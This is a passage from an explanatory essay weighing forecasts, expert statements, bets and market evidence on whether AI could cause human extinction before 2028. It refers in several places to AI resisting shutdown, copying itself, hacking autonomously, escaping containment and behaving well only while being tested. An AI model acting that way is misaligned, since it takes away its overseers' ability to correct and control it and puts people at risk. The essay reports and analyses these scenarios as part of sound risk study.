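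Alexander still didn't think these faults explained the low numbers. Most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so learning that it might come sooner would not necessarily change their view of what would happen next. He reluctantly lowered his own estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 33% to 20–25%.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, gives some support to the lower estimates. The five AI experts who scored best gave a median of 0.0003% for extinction by 2030, about one-seventieth of the figure for all the AI experts. But five is a tiny group, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, which may only show that they know each other's opinions.

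Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later organised a collaboration between sceptics, who gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and worried experts, who gave 20%. Someone who trusts the tournament's two groups equally could average their medians for 2030, which gives one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, because the experts' much larger number makes up nearly all of the average. A person can keep an estimate near one in a million only if they are almost certain that the AI experts are wrong.

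### A newer forecast of a smaller disaster

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2030, which again means killing over 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

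The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The experts therefore thought the pace of AI mattered most in the near term. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which helps to explain this view.

Neither figure is a chance of extinction, because a disaster that left seven billion people alive would count. The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to convert them. Its AI experts considered extinction by 2030 about one-seventeenth as likely as a catastrophe, and its superforecasters one-hundredth. With those ratios, the 1% becomes a chance of extinction by 2030 of between one in 1,700 and one in 10,000. The 0.08% becomes one in 22,000 to one in 125,000. If the risk is the same in every month until the end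 of 2030, the chances for the next thirteen months are:

- one in 7,000 to one in 40,000 with rapid progress
- one in 90,000 to one in 500,000 with slow progress

The ratios come from different people who answered four years earlier, so only the rough size of these results is meaningful. The lowest result is still about 20 times Grilo's yearly rate.

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply about a 15% chance of one by 2031. Some forecasters expected such disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

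The word "catastrophe" can mislead here. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study whose definition included economic losses of more than $100 billion. The study's 272 experts gave much higher probabilities, but an event could meet their definition without killing anybody.

### What people close to the technology say

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but gave disempowerment a significant chance, and another thought full extinction "fairly hard". The group was not meant to represent AI researchers in general. People who thought the danger was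 small would have had little reason to attend, and one critic who knew the event said its organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas.

AI researchers more broadly are less worried, but they disagree even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question with no deadline. Their median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

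Several prominent people have made statements with dates or conditions. The differences between them are easy to lose when others repeat them.

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, with Yudkowsky | 2025 | Everyone dies | None | Near certain, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
| Hinton | Reported July 2025 | Human extinction | 20 to 30 years | 10–20% |
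| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | "High risk" |
| Jurkovic | 26 November 2026 | Takeover, or severe disruption of people's way of life | End of 2027 | 5–20% |
| Jurkovic | 26 November 2026 | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | About 50%, without a deliberate slowdown |

Hubinger's estimate is the clearest statement about literal extinction. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in an X post quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*. He was giving his own opinion, not Anthropic's, and he rated the risk from existing models as low. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* reports that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so his estimate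 depends on a technology that did not exist when he wrote.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, first gave about a 10% chance of extinction within 20 to 30 years and later raised it to between 10% and 20%, according to Net.hr's *'Kum' umjetne inteligencije upozorava*. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that by November 2026 he also accepted 10% within a decade as a reasonable estimate, though he did not offer it as his own forecast. The same article says Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, although he thinks AI could make cyberattacks and biological weapons more dangerous.

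In the first of three lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He called the chance of takeover a "coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he gave no deadline for this estimate and hopes the real chance is much lower. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" in his second lecture.

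Nikola Jurkovic, the METR researcher who wrote to his family in November, is the only one of these people to give odds for the end of 2027. Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* (2026) reports that he saw a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an uncontrolled AI had taken over or because AI had badly disrupted their way of life. A long failure of power and banking could qualify even if nearly everyone survived. He advised his family to keep some cash and about two weeks of food and water, which would help in such a disruption but not against an AI trying to kill everyone.

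News reports made his estimate sound more definite than it was. *Worse than Covid* (2026) gives only the upper figure of 20%. It also quotes him as unsure whether "we will live to the next" Thanksgiving, which sounds like a prediction about death. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) uses his longer-range number but omits that it also covers disempowerment and assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down.

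### Converting a ten-year figure

Hubinger's 10% covers ten years. If the risk is the same in every month, and *P* is the chance over the whole period *T*, the chance over a shorter period *t* is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

If the monthly risk is constant, a 10% chance over 120 months implies about a 1.1% chance over thirteen months (1 − 0.9^(13/120)). Hubinger said "over" 10%, so 1.1% is a minimum under this assumption. By the same formula, Hinton's earlier range becomes 0.4% to 1.2%, and the safety leaders' 25% by 2100 becomes about 0.4%, although their figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

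But constant risk is a poor assumption, and the 1.1% figure could be too high or too low. It is probably too high if the danger comes from superintelligence, since nobody has built one. The risk would be close to zero until one existed, and the lag would delay extinction further. The figure could be too low because the first superintelligence might either kill everyone or help people prevent later systems from doing so. The risk would then be concentrated around its arrival and fall afterwards, so someone who expected it in early 2027 and a very short lag would put much of the decade's risk before 2028. Strict regulation in the 2030s would also put a larger share of the risk in the earlier years, by making the later ones safer.

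The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice. Every row assumes a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, starting now.

| How the risk changes over the ten years | Chance in the first thirteen months |
|---|---|
| Half of it comes before 2028 | 5% |
| It stays constant | 1.1% |
| It starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed | 0.12%, or about 1 in 800 |
| It starts at zero and rises with the square of the time elapsed | 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,500 |
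| There is none in the first two years | 0 |

The tournament's participants gave estimates for several dates, which show how they expected the risk to change over time. The AI experts' estimate for 2050 was 55 times their estimate for 2030, slightly more than if the annual risk grew with the square of the time elapsed, and the superforecasters' estimate rose even faster. A constant annual risk would have produced an increase of only three or four times. It is therefore more natural to read a long-range estimate as implying a steeply rising risk, unless the person who gave it expects superintelligence very soon.

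Hubinger and Grilo could both be right. If the monthly risk grew exponentially and added up to 10% over ten years, the total for the first thirteen months would be only one in ten million if the monthly risk doubled about every five and a half months. AI's time horizons have recently doubled faster than that, though nothing suggests that the risk of extinction grows at the same rate. A ten-year estimate of 10% therefore cannot refute Grilo without further evidence about when the danger would arise.

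Jurkovic's estimate of 5% to 20% already runs to the end of 2027, but it covers takeover or disruption, and he gave no separate figure for extinction by then. Greenblatt's estimates, adjusted for the deadline, gave about a one-in-220 chance that a takeover would lead to extinction by that date. If Jurkovic's whole range referred to takeover, applying that chance would put the risk of extinction between one in 4,400 and one in 1,100. The result should be lower, since part of his range refers to disruption.

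His two estimates also suggest he expects the danger to grow. If the risk were constant, a 50% chance of destruction or disempowerment by the end of 2030 would mean about a 17% chance by the end of 2027. That figure is near the top of his range for 2027, even though the range also includes disruptions people would recover from.

### How much the numbers are worth

Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people should stop publishing such figures. He objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. When someone with Hubinger's job title says "10%", most people assume they are hearing an expert measurement. Christiano largely agrees about the numbers. He said in his lecture that he had no quantitative model and no similar past events to consult, so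 any figure would be a subjective opinion.

This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to one in ten million, so lack of evidence can't justify replacing a large guess with a tiny one. Gold's advice would leave people without numbers, but they would still have to decide how much precaution to take.

Repetition can also make an estimate look better supported than it is. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 AI language models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. Hubinger, Christiano and Jurkovic have better information than a language model's training data, but they read much of the same research and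 belong to the same professional community, so their three warnings should count for less than three independent ones.

Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing. Axios notes that it appeared weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But he also wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which would be unlikely to attract investors, and he had expressed similar fears in 2023.

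The insiders' knowledge is most useful for judging the timing argument. They see how much work AI does inside the companies and how often attempts to control it fail, and they have become more alarmed in the past year. Their experience is much less useful for judging whether an engineered disease could reach every island, or how quickly a hostile AI could build robots. On those questions, an AI researcher who predicts extinction relies on much the same public arguments as everyone else.

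## What bets and market prices reveal

People who doubt a published p(doom) often ask its author to bet on it. A pessimist who was right about extinction couldn't collect afterwards, so the optimist pays first, as Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and pays it back with a large premium if people survive.

In 2017, Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea that AI could cause extinction, bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that misaligned AI would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 plus inflation if he wins. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so the bet is about literal extinction.

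Grilo copied the idea in 2024. He sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn has to pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Caplan's terms, for $250 up front and $500 plus inflation in 2030.

| Bet | Optimist pays | Pessimist repays | Return after inflation | Chance of repayment the optimist needs |
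|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% a year | 94% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% a year | 60% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% a year | At most 61% |

The last column assumes that the optimist could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which is what global shares returned from 1900 to 2022. All three bets double the optimist's money, so the return depends only on how long he has to wait. The higher returns since 2024 don't mean that people have become more afraid.

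### What Grilo's bet shows

By Grilo's count, his money doubles in 3.67 years, a return of about 21% a year (2^(1/3.67) ≈ 1.21). If he had bought shares instead, he could have expected to have about €12,000 at the end. The bet is therefore worth taking if *q*, the chance that Colbourn repays him in full, satisfies

q × 20,000 > 12,000

or in other words, if *q* is above 60%. Grilo made this calculation himself before he agreed.

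Accepting a bet against extinction doesn't show that the bettor thinks the risk is negligible. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* puts the expected payment from Colbourn at 90% of the money. Someone who trusted Colbourn equally but saw a 30% chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would expect to receive 63% and still come out ahead.

No bet of this kind could test an estimate as small as Grilo's. Suppose someone lends €10,000 until the end of 2027 and loses it only if everyone dies. The lender would need about €101 in extra interest to make up for a 1% chance of extinction, but only a tenth of a cent at Grilo's yearly rate. Any doubt about whether the borrower will repay matters far more than that. Grilo's 10% allowance for missing money is about 250,000 times his estimate of the chance of extinction over the same period.

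One commenter thought the doubt was serious, because a person who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to keep a promise that comes due after that. Grilo answered that the world would probably look about as risky in 2027 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. Colbourn considered offering his house as security to other bettors, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

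### Why a pessimist would accept

When Caplan announced his 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage if the world ended either. The same question applies to Colbourn's bet. If he had instead borrowed €10,000 at 10% interest, he would owe about €14,200 in January 2028, rather than €20,000 plus inflation, and he would still owe nothing if everyone died. Someone who believes in doom may therefore have a reason to borrow, but that belief is no reason to choose the bet over a cheaper loan.

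Colbourn replied that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. Mainly, he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger, and he thought a large public bet would persuade more people than a loan. He also expected PauseAI to do more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028.

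These are reasonable motives, but they make the bet a poor guide to Colbourn's beliefs. He would also have been more comfortable with a five-year deadline, but accepted the end of 2027 so that the bet would go ahead. Yudkowsky had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning, so he made his bet as a half-joking attempt to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He warned that the bet did not necessarily express a strong belief.

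Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thinks pessimists would if they took their own view seriously. But a commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that borrowing helps only people who spend the money before repayment is due. Colbourn's overall estimate of about 60% left about a 40% chance that he would need his savings.

Another bet comes closer to testing the survival argument alone. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 plus inflation if someone creates a misaligned superintelligence and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the commenter gains on average if the chance of both happening is above 1%. But the payment depends on superintelligence arriving, so this bet is still partly about timing.

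### The interest-rate test

Two people can make a bet for publicity, but investors buy government bonds to make money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices should reveal whether those investors expect AI to transform the world soon. If people expect to die, they have less reason to save. If they expect to be much richer, they also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. Either way, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, puts this roughly as

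r = ρ + δ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. A 10% yearly chance of extinction adds about 10 points.

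Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

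Rates have risen since then, but by far less than the formula gives. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and 2025. Most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, and news about AI does not explain it. If all investors had shared Colbourn's estimate of a 50% chance of doom within five years, the five-year real rate would have been about 15 percentage points higher. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

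This is evidence that investors did not expect an imminent upheaval, but it doesn't distinguish the timing argument from the survival argument. Rates would be low if investors thought advanced AI was decades away, but also if they expected it next year and thought it would neither kill people nor make them much richer. High rates would be just as ambiguous, since investors might expect either of those outcomes. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls the two extremes "doom" and "bliss", and shows that in its model both affect asset prices in exactly the same way. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* (Caplan) describes a similarly ambiguous bet, on dramatic change by 2044, whether good or bad.

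The test is also too insensitive to detect a small risk of extinction before 2028. A 1% chance of extinction by the end of 2027 would raise the yield on a ten-year bond by only about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the rise that Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain. Grilo's rate would raise it by about a millionth of a percentage point. A 1% chance would raise one-year rates by a percentage point, but those rates also depend heavily on central banks and the state of the economy, which is why Chow and colleagues study long-term rates. Christensen and Rudebusch's measure covers rates five to ten years ahead, so it would not detect a danger confined to 2027.

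### Why rates might stay low anyway

Some economists doubt that even explosive growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar could still be valuable in a much richer world, so saving would still make sense.

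The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about interest rates from two models of AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people who are wealthy when AI arrives will control more of its labour. People therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. But in a later paper quoted by Blockworks, the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. If the later model is right, low rates are weak evidence against fast growth.

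Markets may also be bad at pricing extinction because nobody can profit from predicting it correctly. Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and economics, points out that buying Nvidia shares is a bet that AI will be important, not that it will be deadly. No trade is useful to someone who expects everyone to die without warning. A pessimist who expects other investors to become frightened before the end could bet on higher interest rates, but could go bankrupt waiting for them to agree, even if the prediction is right.

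Corporate investment suggests much more optimism about AI than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending counts against the timing argument, but it is little evidence that the firms expect extinction, since they can recover the money only if their customers survive.

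### Bond yields when new models come out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) looks at how rates changed around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. To see whether chance could explain the changes, it compares them with changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates.

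Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. If faster AI progress made investors expect either doom or explosive growth, yields should have risen.

In a simple version of the theory, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either doom or bliss, by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by half as much. The first effect adds up to 2.9 points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to put the yearly chance of doom or bliss at 2.9% or more in November 2022, when many had barely begun to think about AI. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

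They also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so if only the fear of extinction had changed, their relative price should have stayed the same. But the relative price of longer bonds did change, so investors can't simply have become less afraid of extinction.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Kung and his colleagues have suggested that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its debt safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insurance against an American default. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall when companies keep a model's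 weights (the numbers that make it work) private, but rise when they publish them.

Christensen and Rudebusch also found that long-run real interest rates fell around AI releases, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They used nearly the same list of dates, so this is not independent confirmation. Investors probably do react to AI news, but nobody has shown that they are reacting to the risk of extinction.

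### Prediction markets on extinction

Prediction market prices are often read as probabilities, but they can't be read that way for extinction. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that paid $1 if AI killed everyone by the end of 2027 would be worthless to anyone who held it to the end, because nobody could collect. The opposite contract would pay $1 as long as anyone was alive to collect, so traders have a reason to favour survival whatever they believe. Caplan made the same point when he said he would happily have extended his bet to every possible cause of the end of the world, since he couldn't collect his winnings after any of them.

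The price of the extinction contract might not fall to zero, however. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, they will pay only about 96 cents now for a contract that pays a dollar at the end of 2027 if humanity survives. If the prices of the survival and extinction contracts add up to a dollar, the extinction contract costs about 4 cents even when nobody thinks extinction is possible. Websites that award points instead of money avoid this distortion, but their users also know they can't lose points for wrongly predicting survival, because nobody would be left to deduct them.

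People can bet more easily on events they would survive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August agreement in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's group gains on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The result will be useful evidence about the timing argument, but will come six years too late to help judge the risk before 2028.

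## What evidence would change each side's estimate

Some results could change people's minds well before 2028. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify such results through a collaboration between eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven worried experts, who were AI safety researchers and other specialists. At the end, the groups' median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were still far apart, at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried experts.

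*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy of under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Its question covered more outcomes than extinction and a much longer period than the one ending in 2027. The researchers also recruited people they expected to disagree, so the gap between the participants' estimates is wider than it would be between two people chosen at random.

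The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Their estimates barely changed from where they started, at 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

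### How they scored the questions

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. For 37 of them, nearly all with a deadline around 2030, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers used those numbers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

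A good crux needs a real chance of an answer that changes someone's mind. If *p* is a person's current estimate and *q* is their estimate after hearing an answer, the size of the change is

D(q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of the question is the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

V = P(yes) × D(q if yes) + P(no) × D(q if no)

Without the logarithms, changes between very low probabilities, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%, would count for almost nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would let the person know for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

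In one example, Alice sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Although the question sounds important, its answer is only about 2% as valuable to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

### Which questions mattered

This table gives median answers to some of the questions. Before hearing any answer, the median sceptic gave an estimate of 0.1% and the median worried participant gave 25%.

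| What would happen by about 2030 | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: catastrophe by 2100 if yes | Worried group: chance of a yes | Worried group: catastrophe by 2100 if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 at least a 5% chance | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
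| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI causes two large disasters, the second worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

The most valuable question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. Even these questions had only 1.15% and 2.43%, respectively, of the value of a perfect one. Participants seem to have assumed that a change of mind by these people would mean something important had happened. But the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

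Some popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

The question about METR did most to narrow the gap between the two sides. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would reduce the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. If the answer were yes, the pair would move further apart, because the worried member would rise to about 30% while the sceptic would hardly move. If it were no, the worried member would fall to about 19%. The two sides would therefore converge mainly if years passed without anyone finding these abilities.

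### What the rest of the disagreement was about

No single question could close more than a small part of the gap, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once. Both groups expected powerful AI, giving roughly a 90% chance that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought robotics, slow adoption and the many jobs that still needed people would hold AI back.

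The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, but the worried group's rose to 32%. The sceptics also doubted that AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and expected society to respond well to early signs of danger.

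These differences stemmed from a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted, while the worried group thought survival would require many separate things to go right. Each side can multiply its own list of probabilities and get a small number, for extinction in one case and survival in the other. The answer therefore depends heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default, and an experiment that settled one step would not change that.

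The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of this work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

### Which questions have answers by now

Most of these questions can resolve to yes early but can resolve to no only at the deadline. So although a no on the METR question would bring the two sides' estimates closer together, that cannot happen before 2028.

The question about disabling an AI that seeks power may already have been answered. The organisers' list of qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking, which OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's pause in training afterwards may not have been an attempt to "disable or destroy" a system. If the answer is yes, the participants' own forecasts imply that the median sceptic's estimate should now be 0.2% and the median worried participant's should be 30%. Both estimates would be higher than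 before, and the gap between them would be wider in percentage points.

The METR question requires a finding that AI has all three abilities in realistic conditions, which the 2026 incidents don't provide. Its wording is also vague. A commenter on a post about the study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI could pass the shutdown test by running several copies that restart one another, or would have to break into secure private computing clusters. Breaking into the clusters would be far harder, and a dispute over which is required could easily continue past the deadline.

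The five alignment researchers seem unlikely to give the worried group the good news it hoped for. Two of them, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, have given stark warnings since 2025. If neither halves his estimate, the good news would require all three of the others to halve theirs.

### What four people would need to see

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends judging separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it won't. Two people may both estimate a risk at one in 1,000, one because she has good evidence of safety and the other because he has no evidence either way. A new result should usually change his estimate more than hers.

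The same separation helps with the timing and survival arguments. This table lists results that should substantially change each person's estimate if they appeared by the end of 2027.

| Person | What they would need to see | Which argument it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Defender of the timing argument | A company's AI develops a clearly better successor without people supplying ideas or repairing failures | Timing only |
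| Critic of the timing argument | Agents get no better at day-long research tasks for most of 2027, although companies keep adding chips and agents | Timing only |
| Defender of the survival argument | Machines run a supply chain for months, including mining, power and their own spare parts, without human labour | Both |
| Defender of the survival argument | Specialists working in secret find a method that could reach isolated communities within weeks | Survival only |
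| Critic of the survival argument | Skilled testers spend months trying to get the best agents to escape containment, and every attempt fails | Survival only |
| Critic of the survival argument | A large trial finds that the best models give trained biologists little help with dangerous work | Survival only |

Research automation is the most informative of these results for the timing argument, because the two sides make different predictions about it. Suppose a critic gives a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, and a sceptic gives 5%. Someone who trusts them equally should be 91% confident in the critic's view if it arrives, and 34% confident if it doesn't. But its arrival would not show that AI had the goal of killing anyone or the ability to do it. And if it arrived in December 2027, it would be alarming for 2028 but would hardly change the risk before the deadline.

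A self-maintaining supply chain would affect both arguments, because it would mean that AI was far more capable than most people expected and no longer had to keep human workers alive. But its absence would prove very little, since almost nobody expects one by the end of 2027.

Containment tests can support only limited confidence. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 3,000 failed attempts to show a rate below one in 1,000, and 30 million to show one below one in ten million. The result would also apply only to the systems they tested, and a more capable AI might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

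A trial of biological uplift, the extra help AI gives someone trying to make a biological weapon, would need to be much larger than the one with 153 beginners. If as few people succeeded without AI as in that trial, researchers would need around 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the odds of success. Finding 800 trained biologists would be hard, so researchers would probably have to measure easier tasks or accept less certainty. The result would also matter to someone who relied only on the timing argument, because that argument doesn't cover misuse of existing AI.

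Faster economic growth is not in the table because people disagree about whether it would suggest a higher or lower risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said it would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. For the same reason, 30% growth, which Grilo used as a stand-in for advanced AI, might not settle his argument with Colbourn even if it happened.

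Asking what would change someone's mind also tests whether their current estimate makes sense. A person's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If Grilo would raise his one in ten million to one in 1,000 after seeing fully automated AI research in early 2027, he can give that result at most a one in 10,000 chance. Someone who thinks it is more likely than that can either raise their estimate now or say that even automated research wouldn't worry them much, which relies on the survival argument.

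### Why survival to January 2028 proves little

If people are alive in January 2028, Grilo will win his bet, but that won't show that his estimate was right. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in each of two estimates of the chance of extinction by the end of 2027, one of 10% and one of almost zero. Survival is 90% likely under the first estimate and nearly certain under the second, so after seeing people survive, that person should still be 47% confident in the 10% estimate.

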